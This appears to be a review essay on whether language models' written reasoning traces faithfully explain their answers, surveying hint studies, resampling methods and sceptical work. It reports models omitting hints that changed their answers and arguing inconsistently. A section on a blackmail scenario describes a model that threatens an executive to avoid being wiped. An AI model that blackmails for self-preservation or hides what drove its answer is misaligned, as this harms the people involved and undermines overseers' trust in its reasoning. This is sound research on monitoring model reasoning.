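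Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When Maier casually set one cord swinging, stuck participants typically thought within 45 seconds of using it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint. If he had earlier twirled a weight on a cord, which helped no one, people credited the twirling instead.

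Nisbett and Wilson argued from such results that people explain their judgments by working out what would plausibly have caused them, not by observing the processes behind them. Their reports are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. If a model produces its trace in a similar way, the trace will sound plausible whether or not it is true.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also argued that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier work was selective and that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the data.

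Ericsson and Simon's reply in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) is more relevant to traces. It distinguishes thinking aloud during a task from explaining the task afterwards. People thinking aloud voice information already in short-term memory. If they are asked later what caused a choice, they may have to infer the cause because they never attended to it. Ericsson and Simon attributed the inaccurate reports to these later questions about causes.

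A trace is closer to thinking aloud than a later explanation is, because the model writes the trace before the answer. Hao and colleagues inserted a reason into models' traces that led them to leave out Einstein, then asked the models why they had done so. When the reason was a hatred of humans, the three models acknowledged it in only 1% to 18% of their replies. With milder reasons, the range was 14% to 71%. The models mostly offered other explanations, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. So doubts about what a model says afterwards don't automatically extend to its trace, which in these cases contained the reason that changed the answer. But Ericsson and Simon trusted thinking aloud because of a theory of human memory, and that theory doesn't establish that a model writes down whatever is influencing it.

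### Leaving out a cause and misstating one

The stocking and detergent studies show two different faults. Since the stockings were identical, any difference in quality that a shopper cited was imaginary. But a student who said "my mother uses Tide" may have correctly named something that helped, while leaving out the word pair. Nisbett and Wilson granted that their participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

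This distinction is central to Zaman and Srivastava's defence of traces. Many experiments add a hint to a question, select the runs in which the model switches to the hinted answer, and count a trace as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava object that such a trace may only be incomplete. This fits one of their examples, in which a model given a hint writes a trace that treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear of obstacles. If the model reached its answer through this strained reading, the trace includes a real step towards the answer but omits the hint that prompted it.

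They also have evidence that such traces influence the answer. They took traces that a hint had shaped but that never mentioned the hint, and attached them to the original question without the hint. When the hint had been a professor's opinion, this made the hinted answer more likely in all three of the small models they tested. Part of the hint's influence therefore came through the written steps. Often the hint also influenced the answer directly, and the trace could not account for that influence.

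The forum post defends omissions on the ground that nobody expects a person's account of a decision to list every factor behind it. That is fair, but some omissions matter more than others. A fire investigator may leave out the oxygen in the room because it was also there on all the days without a fire. A pupil who explains an exam answer without mentioning that they saw the answer key has left out the reason they gave that answer rather than another. A hint that switches the model's answer is more like the answer key than the oxygen.

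To see whether models omit hints consistently, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 traces for each question. They then calculated the chance that at least one of k traces ending in the hinted answer would acknowledge the hint:

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledge the hint's influence, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that none of k traces picked at random from the n acknowledges the hint. If 10 of 100 such traces acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%.

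Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reached about 0.9 at k = 16 with the hint that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Results for all three models were nearly flat with two other hints, one that put the answer in the question's metadata and one that marked it with black squares. Among the larger models, Qwen3-32B showed some increase for all three hints.

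Zaman and Srivastava read the rise as a sign that the traces are incomplete, since extra samples wouldn't help if the model were simply unfaithful. They reply to the objection that the measure only reflects a few honest runs by arguing that random honesty would not produce a steady rise, or such different curves for different hints. Neither argument is convincing, because the formula guarantees a rise whenever some traces acknowledge the hint and others don't, and the different curves could reflect different rates of acknowledgement. On one set of science questions, Gemma acknowledged the professor in 246 of 1,427 switched answers (17%) and the metadata in 10 of 2,282 (0.4%). If every question had those rates, 16 traces would include at least one acknowledgement about 95% of the time for the professor and 7% for the metadata.

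The figure of 0.9 is also unreliable because the model that judged the traces made many mistakes. When Zaman and Srivastava checked it against 100 traces they had labelled by hand, only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the traces that contained no acknowledgement. At that rate, a set of 16 such traces would produce at least one false acknowledgement more than 80% of the time. The flat curves show that the judge wasn't this error-prone with every hint, but its mistakes may account for much of the professor's curve.

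It is better established that traces ending in the same hinted answer differ in whether they mention the hint's influence. Given the same question, hint and answer, one person might read that the professor's view settled the matter, while another reads only about electricity. How often traces mention this influence depends on the model. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer to a difficult science question.

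The trace that leaves out the hint may be no worse an explanation of its own run. Suppose a model picks answer B in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 60 of 100 with one. The hint accounts for the extra 50, but as many as 10 of the 60 might have reached B anyway, by reasoning that didn't use the professor's hint. For those runs, a trace that doesn't mention the hint could be both faithful and complete. Zaman and Srivastava accept that their measure can't distinguish this case from one where the hint shaped every run and the model only sometimes mentioned it.

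## The view that the whole distribution of traces is the explanation

If a hint raises the number of runs that end in answer B from 10 in 100 to 60 in 100, no single trace can show that increase. Measuring it takes many runs with the hint and many without it. Some researchers conclude that they should study the whole distribution of traces the model might write, including how likely each trace is and how those probabilities shift when the prompt or part of a trace changes.

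*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues for this view in detail. It calls the study of a single trace "fundamentally inadequate". The argument starts from sampling. The model and the question determine how probable each trace is, but which one appears also depends on random draws, and we learn nothing from those draws about how the model reasons.

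Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model implements a distribution over outputs rather than a function with one output per input, so forcing it to repeat a single output hides the properties most worth studying.

But a distribution alone explains very little. Saying that the model answered 108 because 90% of its traces end in 108 only restates the tendency. The explanation has to come from comparisons. The claim that the step 3 × 2 = 6 influenced the answer means that 108 would have been less likely without that step, which a run that includes the step can't show.

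A single trace can also be a poor guide to how a model handles a problem. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, generated one trace per competition problem, cut it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and had the model finish the solution from each cut. The most common of the resulting answers was often right when the original answer was wrong, and using it raised accuracy by up to 13% on one competition. One trace ended in 50, but the most common answer from its intermediate points was 96, which was correct. The original trace may well show where that run went wrong, but it doesn't show that the model usually recovers.

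### Measuring what one sentence changes

Since the full distribution is too large to compute, researchers cut a trace at some point and let the model continue afresh many times, a method called resampling. Each completed continuation is a rollout. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to measure how much a given sentence affects the answer:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times.
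2. Discard the rollouts in which the model's replacement sentence means much the same as the original.
3. Restore the original sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
4. Compare the answers in the two sets of rollouts.

Discarding replacements that mean the same as the original sentence matters because a model often writes the same thing again. If 90 of the 100 replacements restated the original, the two sets would look alike even if the sentence were crucial. Bogdan and colleagues compare meanings using sentence embeddings, and keep a replacement only if it is less similar to the original than two sentences in their data typically are to each other.

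They compare the two sets by Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = sum over answers a of P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)]

P(a) is the share of rollouts that give answer a without the sentence, and Q(a) is the share with it. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they differ more. It is infinite if some answer appears only without the sentence, so in practice zero counts need a small correction.

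Suppose 80% of rollouts give 108 when the sentence is present and 78% do when it is absent. If we group all other answers together, the divergence is 0.78 × ln(0.78/0.80) + 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.20), or about 0.001. If the rate without the sentence is 40% instead, the divergence is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.80) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.20), or about 0.38. A drop 20 times as large therefore gives a divergence about 300 times as large.

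With 100 rollouts in each set, chance often produces a gap of about five percentage points, and the average divergence between two sets with the same true rate is about 0.01. A divergence of 0.001 for one sentence therefore means the test found no effect, though the true effect could still be a few points.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely. If 50% of rollouts give 108 with the sentence, the divergence is 0.02 whether the rate without it is 40% or 60%, though the sentence helps in one case and hurts in the other. The divergence can also be large when the probability of the answer of interest hasn't changed. If half the rollouts give 108 with or without the sentence, but removing it changes the shares of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%, the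 divergence is 0.42. Du and colleagues prefer a signed measure called advantage, which tracks the probability of one chosen outcome. KL divergence is still a reasonable way to measure whether a sentence changed the distribution of answers at all.

### Sentences that redirect a trace

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, using ten hard maths problems that it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace per problem. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work had more effect on the answer than those that recalled facts or did calculations. They call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

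One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first tried a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of rollouts that reached the correct answer, 19, kept falling. In sentence 13 the model decided to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. The later calculations followed from that decision.

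Earlier researchers had often interrupted a model partway and made it answer at once. Sentence 13 looks unimportant by that test, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion and still can't give the right answer. Resampling lets the model finish the work, so the effect of the decision becomes visible.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, warns against reading every such rise as a breakthrough. If each continuation has a limited number of tokens, success can rise simply because less work remains. Bulut compared continuing a partial trace with starting again on the same total number of tokens, using 89 maths problems and two small models. Only one of the 178 problem-model pairs met the criteria for a partial trace providing a benefit that fresh computation couldn't, although in 84 pairs the model never solved the problem reliably enough to test this. The concern is greatest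 with short continuations, and Bulut's allowed only 1,024 tokens of reasoning. It is less of a concern in the base-16 case, because the success rate was falling just before sentence 13 even as the remaining work shrank.

### Content that comes back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its content. Suppose someone cuts off the bus trace just before "3 × 2 = 6 hours" and the model writes "Let me list what we know" instead. The replacement passes the similarity filter, but the model works out the six hours two sentences later. The rollout then counts as one without that step, even though the step appears in it.

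Macar and colleagues measure this tendency with a resilience score. After resampling, they find the sentence in the new continuation that most resembles the original. If it is close enough, they cut the trace there and resample again, repeating this until no sentence is close enough. The score is the number of rounds in which the content reappears.

They also define a stricter measure of importance, counterfactual++, which uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appears at the cut or later. They again use KL divergence to compare the answers in these rollouts with the answers when the sentence is present.

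### Does stated self-preservation lead to blackmail?

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario created by Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional consulting firm. The emails reveal that the firm will wipe Alex at 5 pm, that only the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by blackmailing him, and their traces may contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Readers naturally take such a sentence as the model's motive.

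The researchers took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open models and resampled at every sentence. In all four models, statements about survival were the easiest type of content to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their importance on the strict measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With just two outcomes and a blackmail rate near 80%, that would be a change of two or three percentage points. Plans, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten to expose him, were more important. The simpler measure had given every type of sentence roughly the same importance.

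Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival look more like rationalisations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't treat it as proof that self-preservation plays no part. They are right to be cautious, because Alex's threat of being wiped stays in the prompt whichever sentence they remove from the trace. The experiment therefore tests whether stating the goal of survival matters, but not whether the threat does, and a plan to stop the wipe serves that goal without mentioning it.

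The result for plans is less secure, because the strict measure selects rollouts partly by what happens later in them. Suppose someone removes a plan to threaten Kyle, and 60 of 100 rollouts return to the plan and end in blackmail while the other 40 do neither. The blackmail rate after removal is 60%, but under the strict measure it is zero, because only the 40 are counted. Some of the measured importance of plans may therefore come from how the rollouts are selected. This bias would tend to exaggerate effects, so it doesn't explain why the figure for statements about survival is so small.

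### Text the model would have written itself

In many experiments on traces, researchers insert a sentence they wrote themselves. On the distribution view this is risky, because the model might almost never produce the altered trace. Macar and colleagues call such edits off-policy. Their on-policy alternative is to resample at the chosen point until the model itself writes a sentence with the desired meaning, such as one that expresses doubt about the plan.

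In the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, sentences from researchers, other models or the same model's other traces mostly had little effect on the outcome. Sentences that the model produced in context had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. In their conference slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that foreign text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

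A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that the model's own sentences work better because they address the plan at hand. One of them, "However, that's speculative", came straight after a far-fetched idea about who might have Kyle's passcode. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could apply to anything.

The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. On maths problems, 32% of the model's own sentences had no visible effect on the next lines of the trace, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. Hao and colleagues also changed their models' lists a great deal with a sentence they had written themselves, though it was close to an order. So off-policy edits can have large effects, but when one has no effect, that is weak evidence that the same thought would have had none if the model had arrived at it unprompted.

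### How a hint works its way into a trace

Zaman and Srivastava found that a trace shaped by a hint could carry some of the hint's influence to a prompt without the hint. Macar and colleagues asked where in the trace this influence lies. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with and without a professor's opinion favouring a wrong answer, running each version 100 times. On 40 questions, the model chose that answer at least ten percentage points more often when the opinion was included. For each of these questions, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer but didn't mention the hint.

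They then added the first sentence of the trace to the question without the hint and collected 100 rollouts, repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the increase. The word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders something, was also 30% less common in traces written with the hint.

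Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. In their account, the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to go back and check, but the model still reasons its way to the answer. If so, someone looking for one false sentence in the trace may not find it.

The rising curves are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Any trace that ends in B should make B more likely as researchers attach more of it, whether or not a hint shaped it, because the last sentences nearly state the answer. Researchers would need to compare these curves with curves from traces that reached B without a hint to isolate the hint's contribution, and the published graph doesn't include any. The drop in "Wait" is a better sign of a diffuse bias, because it comes from comparing traces with and without hints.

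*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of influence without resampling. It keeps one written response fixed and measures how adding a suggestion to the prompt changes the probability of each next token. This removes the noise from comparing different responses. The method still treats the model's behaviour as a set of probabilities, but examines them along a single trace.

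### Names and résumés

The résumé study in *Thought Branches* comes closest to using a distribution of traces to explain a tendency. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers varied only the candidate's name, using names typical of Black women, white women, Black men and white men. Models almost never mention race or gender when they make such decisions, so a single trace is unlikely to reveal bias.

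Macar and colleagues used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied, averaging 46% "yes". They collected 500 traces for each résumé and type of name, and resampled once from each sentence. One rollout gives almost no information about a single sentence's effect, so they grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the "yes" rate within each cluster.

Sentences that recalled the question, which was only whether to interview the candidate, raised the "yes" rate on all eight résumés, by up to 7.5 percentage points. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points. "Okay, let's see" apparently lowered it by 1.6 points on one résumé and raised it by 2.0 on another, which suggests that differences of about two points can be noise. According to the study, comments that a candidate was overqualified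 were harmful, but "So maybe he's overqualified" had a small positive effect on four of the résumés.

The researchers then compared Black women's names with white men's. Sentences that were more common for the Black women tended to raise the "yes" rate, but the correlation was modest (0.25). Using a regression, they estimated that, on average, 77.5% of the gap in "yes" rates between the two groups was associated with differences in which sentences appeared.

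This average isn't a reliable measure of how much of the bias the sentences caused, because it comes from regression rather than resampling, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. Macar and colleagues point out the danger of relying on correlations. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" comes before a "no" 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already determined the answer. Any cluster of such sentences would inflate the regression's estimate. Still, the study found a pattern across hundreds of traces that nobody could have found in a single trace.

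### Merging many traces into one graph

Resampling shows which sentences matter but doesn't give an overview of the possible traces. Some researchers therefore merge many traces into one graph, in which each node is a step and links show which steps lead to which.

*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break each trace into steps and identify the premises of each step. Steps from different traces are grouped by the similarity of their embeddings, and a language model checks that the steps in each group are equivalent. The weight of a basic fact is the share of traces that include it. For any other step, that share is multiplied by the average weight of the step's premises. If different traces support a step with different premises, the method uses the best-supported set.

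For example, 12 traces for the bus question might include seven that use the hours-first path, four that use the daily path and one that averages the speeds. All 12 include the timetable and speeds, so those facts have weight 1. If we treat each path as one step, the hours-first path gets a weight of 7/12, or 0.58, and the daily path gets 4/12, or 0.33. The answer 108 appears in 11 traces and its best support is the hours-first path, so it gets 11/12 × 0.58, or 0.53. The method would present the hours-first path as the main justification and keep the daily path as an alternative.

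Parulekar and colleagues mostly combined traces from four models, but they also tested 12 traces from one model at a time, which shared 36.9% of their steps. Across the four models and seven sets of questions, the graph gave the right answer on 101 questions where simple voting was wrong, and voting was right on 72 where the graph was wrong. In a study with 18 people, those who saw graphs were about as accurate as those who saw vote tallies at finding the central step behind an answer and the step where two answers diverged. The median time per question was 3.4 minutes with graphs and 5.1 with vote tallies.

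*GraphPO* (2026) merges similar states from one model's rollouts for a different purpose, to avoid redundant exploration during training. It lets traces that reach equivalent states share continuations. This makes sense only if what happens next depends mainly on the state a trace has reached rather than on how it got there.

A graph of this kind describes the distribution well, but its weights measure how often steps appear, not whether they affect the answer. In the bus example, the timetable has the maximum weight because every trace repeats it from the question. To test a common step's effect, someone would still have to remove it and resample.

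### Cost, similarity and the choice of prompts

The main practical objection to resampling is the amount of computation it takes. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Taking 100 rollouts at each sentence means 14,400 rollouts per trace. If each rollout is about as long as the text it replaces, the analysis takes about 30 million tokens, over 7,000 times the length of the trace. Macar and colleagues accept that this rules out monitoring a model in real time. They expect to reduce the computation by choosing which sentences to resample, and their résumé study used only one rollout per sentence.

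Methods that need less compute measure something slightly different. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, estimate a step's importance from the scores the network assigns to possible answers at the end of that step. This requires no new traces, but it may undervalue a decision like sentence 13 in the base-16 problem, which helps only after more work. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one sentence at a time and measure how much less likely the original later text becomes. The number of passes through the network grows only in proportion to the number of sentences.

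Relying on sentence similarity is a more serious weakness, because embeddings can confuse a change of wording with a change of method, as Lee and colleagues showed for maths solutions. Du and colleagues add that the filter becomes unstable when the model almost always writes the same next sentence. If only five of 100 replacements differ from the original, each of those five rollouts moves the estimated answer rate by 20 percentage points.

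Bogdan and colleagues can reply that they got related results from a test without the filter, in which they blocked the network from using a given sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20. This gives some support to general patterns, such as the importance of planning, but little to the score of any one sentence. Averaging over many sentences also makes the general patterns more reliable, provided the filter's mistakes don't all fall on one type of sentence.

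The experiments also cover few prompts: one main blackmail scenario, 40 hinted questions, eight résumés and ten maths problems. Researchers chose many of these because their outcomes varied; resampling can't detect anything if every rollout ends the same way. Macar and colleagues present their work as a proof of concept. They could fairly add that a distribution of traces always belongs to a particular prompt, so an explanation of what a model does with one prompt needn't generalise. A general claim about what drives models to blackmail would still need many more scenarios.

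### From many traces to one answer

A fact about a population may not explain a single case. Smoking raises the rate of lung cancer, but it doesn't follow that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer. Likewise, we can know that a hint shifts the distribution of answers without knowing whether it changed the answer in the run we are reading. Siegler's study of children's addition illustrates a related problem, that an average can describe a method no child used on most trials.

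The worry about averages is the easier one to answer. A graph or a set of clusters can keep different approaches separate, so the distribution view doesn't require reducing the traces to a single average.

Defenders can reply to the objection about single cases that resampling doesn't have to start from the whole population. Bogdan and colleagues keep the part of a particular run before a chosen sentence, so their results concern the ways that run could have continued. This is much closer to the single case than a statistic about all runs. It is like knowing how a disease progresses in patients who share one patient's entire medical history up to a given date.

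Some uncertainty remains even then, as with the hint. If a sentence raises the chance of the answer 108 from 40% to 80%, the rates don't show whether this particular answer depended on that sentence.

Defenders can also say that critics confuse the model's tendency with a single run. The distribution better explains why the model usually answers 108 or favours some candidates. For a single run, the distribution provides the comparison needed to judge how much a step mattered, but the trace is still needed to show which steps the run contained.

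Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish effects on a distribution of traces from effects within one given trace. In the bus example, their method would probably show that deleting "3 × 2 = 6 hours" makes the later text "6 × 12" much less likely, so the rest of this trace depends heavily on the step. Resampling would show a smaller effect on the answer. Of the 45 runs in 100 that don't take the hours-first path, 35 reach 108 by adding up the days, so the model would still reach 108 about 78% of the time without the step.

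## The view that no written trace explains the answer

If the model still reaches 108 about 78% of the time without the step "3 × 2 = 6 hours", that step may look unnecessary. A sceptic goes further and argues that no written trace explains the answer, because the answer comes from the computation inside the network. On this view, collecting more traces wouldn't help, because none of them would explain the answer either.

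Barez and colleagues make a detailed case for distrusting traces, in response to the common practice of using them to interpret models. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought did this. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). Their conclusion is milder than full scepticism. They object to relying on a trace without further checks, but allow that traces may help models through complex tasks.

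### A justification that could have been different

Besides soundness and completeness, Barez and colleagues require the steps of a trace to be causally relevant. Their test is to replace a statement with its opposite. If the model still gives the same answer, the statement was irrelevant. More generally, they hold that a justification is worse the more someone can change it without changing the conclusion.

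The variety among traces seems to count heavily against them by this standard. Replacing the hours-first path with the daily path still gives 108. Each trace looks worse as a justification when the model has more approaches, because any one of them is easier to replace.

But swapping one correct derivation for another is different from negating a step. If someone changes 6 hours at 12 km/h to 5 hours in the hours-first trace, a model that follows its own text will get 5 × 12 + 4 × 9 = 96. The trace then passes the test, even though the daily path would also have led to 108. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has many proofs, and having alternatives doesn't make any of them worse. The sceptic's case would be stronger if the model still answered 108 after the edit.

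Barez and colleagues also argue that a written trace can describe at most one of the routes a network takes to an answer, because a trace gives one step after another and a network may follow several routes at once. To work out 24 ÷ 3, they suggest, a network may simultaneously recall the fact, recognise the 8 times table and do the division. It may also have several routes to √144, and if researchers block one, another can take over. If Barez and colleagues are right, the two bus traces could be different partial accounts of much the same computation. Fan and colleagues found numbers from both paths inside one network, which fits this view.

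However, parallel computation doesn't make a trace false. When a trace contains "6 × 12 = 72", the network may have found 72 in several ways at once, but the text gives only the product, which the next steps can use. Barez and colleagues don't require a trace to match the internal computation one to one, so by their standard this step needn't be a problem. A problem would arise if the network reached 108 by a route that bypassed the written 72. Parallel routes make that possible but don't show that it happened. Barez and colleagues also caution that findings from smaller models may not carry over fully to larger ones.

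### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers found two paths working in parallel. The first estimated the sum, and the second worked out its last digit. If the first path puts the sum in the nineties, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5 because 6 + 9 = 15, the answer must be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

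Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of adding. Claude's explanation was wrong about its method, but Claude gave it after the answer, in reply to a question, so it is more like the students' remarks about their mothers' detergent than like thinking aloud. If Claude had written out the carrying before it answered, the written digits might have contributed to the sum.

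Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes another model that adds by solving smaller problems in parallel. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the sum is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. Those remainders also fit 4 and 24, so the model needs others to get 14. No ordinary trace would describe this process. But a trace that contains "6 + 8 = 14" doesn't describe how the network did the addition, so the finding doesn't contradict it.

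Anthropic also compared some written traces with the computation behind them. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's trace matched what the researchers saw inside the model, including an intermediate step for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the trace described a calculation, but the researchers found no sign that the model had done it. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it.

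The match is stronger evidence than the missing calculation, because the method could have missed something. Anthropic says it captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. The square-root case counts against the view that no trace explains an answer.

### Influences that traces leave out

Much of the earlier evidence came from experiments that added a biasing cue to the prompt. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option always had the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their traces contained no mention of the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut traces short after each sentence to test whether the model's answer was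 already fixed. They warned that reasoning can be faithful even if it comes after the conclusion.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often newer models' written reasoning mentions a hint they used. Barez and colleagues report the 2025 rates as about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate depends a good deal on the test, since James Chua and Owain Evans got 59% for DeepSeek-R1. They got only 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning. Jia and colleagues got nearly 90% for Qwen3-8B.

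Even the low rates at which traces acknowledge hints don't establish the sceptical view. Zaman and Srivastava's experiments showed that a trace can leave out a hint and still contain steps that influenced the answer. A quarter or more of the traces did acknowledge the hint, and a sceptic would have to explain why those don't account for the answer either.

### The same answer to opposite questions

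In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful traces without planting anything in the prompts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In one trace, the reason given was that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere.

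The researchers then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same argument leads to yes, but Gemini answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one trace, the reason given was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places so far apart. Someone who saw only one of the two traces would have little reason to suspect that the model applied a different standard to the other question.

Some models instead changed the facts they gave. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether the fantasy novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*. In 7 of 10 runs, it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages. When they reversed the question, all 10 runs gave *The Great Hunt* about 600 pages. The figure for *House of Leaves* stayed at around 700 pages throughout, so the model answered yes to both questions.

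The river and salt flat example is one of 4,834 question pairs and comes from one model. For the main study, Arcuschin and colleagues sampled ten answers to every question from each of 15 models. They flagged a pair if accuracy on its two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors on the less accurate version matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on such questions. These criteria flagged 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and two pairs (0.04%) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short budget for extended thinking. The criteria miss milder inconsistencies, but such low rates are weak evidence for a claim about every trace. The researchers also describe most responses as faithful.

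They also haven't established that the bias comes before the argument. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and those facts might then lead to the answer. If so, each trace could be faithful to its own run. Arcuschin and colleagues reply that in a median of 18% of flagged pairs, the model used the same facts in both versions but argued differently. Different facts therefore can't explain those pairs, but the order of the two names might still have affected which argument the model began, and that argument might then have produced the answer.

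A bias towards "no" would explain better than either trace why Gemini tends to reject both statements. But the bias might not replace the trace as an explanation of a particular run.

The same paper reports illogical steps in traces that reach correct answers to hard competition problems. One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 1 works and tried a single combination for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully, and it correctly concluded that only n = 1 works. In a separate chat, the same model judged this step invalid.

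Arcuschin and colleagues count such traces as unfaithful. But a model, like a person, may rely on a bad step and still recognise it as bad when asked about it. If Claude did guess after one failed attempt, its trace reports the attempt accurately, but the careful examination it describes never happened.

### Word problems that a program can check

Checking thousands of traces for validity is usually hard because someone has to judge each step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using artificial word problems from iGSM, a generator built by Tian Ye and colleagues. iGSM records exactly which quantities each problem requires and how they depend on one another.

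In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in a manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. A marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, so the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

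A program checks that every line of a trace uses the right quantities from earlier lines and that the arithmetic is correct. The trace must also end with the quantity in the question. The researchers call a trace valid if it passes all these checks.

Researchers trained small models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters, on problems of up to 15 operations. One model was trained only on valid traces with no unnecessary steps. On new problems with 15 operations, it got 98.8% right, and only 0.5% of its correct answers came with invalid traces. At 23 operations, well beyond its training, it got 58.0% right, and 750 of its 2,376 correct answers (31.6%) came with invalid traces. Just over half of these 750 traces looked fine until they were compared with the problem.

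The researchers trained other models on traces they had damaged. In some traces, a jumble of tokens replaced the opening sentences, while others came entirely from a different problem. The researchers also trained one model to answer without a trace.

| Traces in the training data | Correct answers, up to 15 operations | Correct answers, exactly 15 operations | Correct answers, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
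| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

A model that always answered 0 would get about 15% right, so the last two models had almost no success at 23 operations. None of the models trained on scrambled or borrowed traces produced a valid trace.

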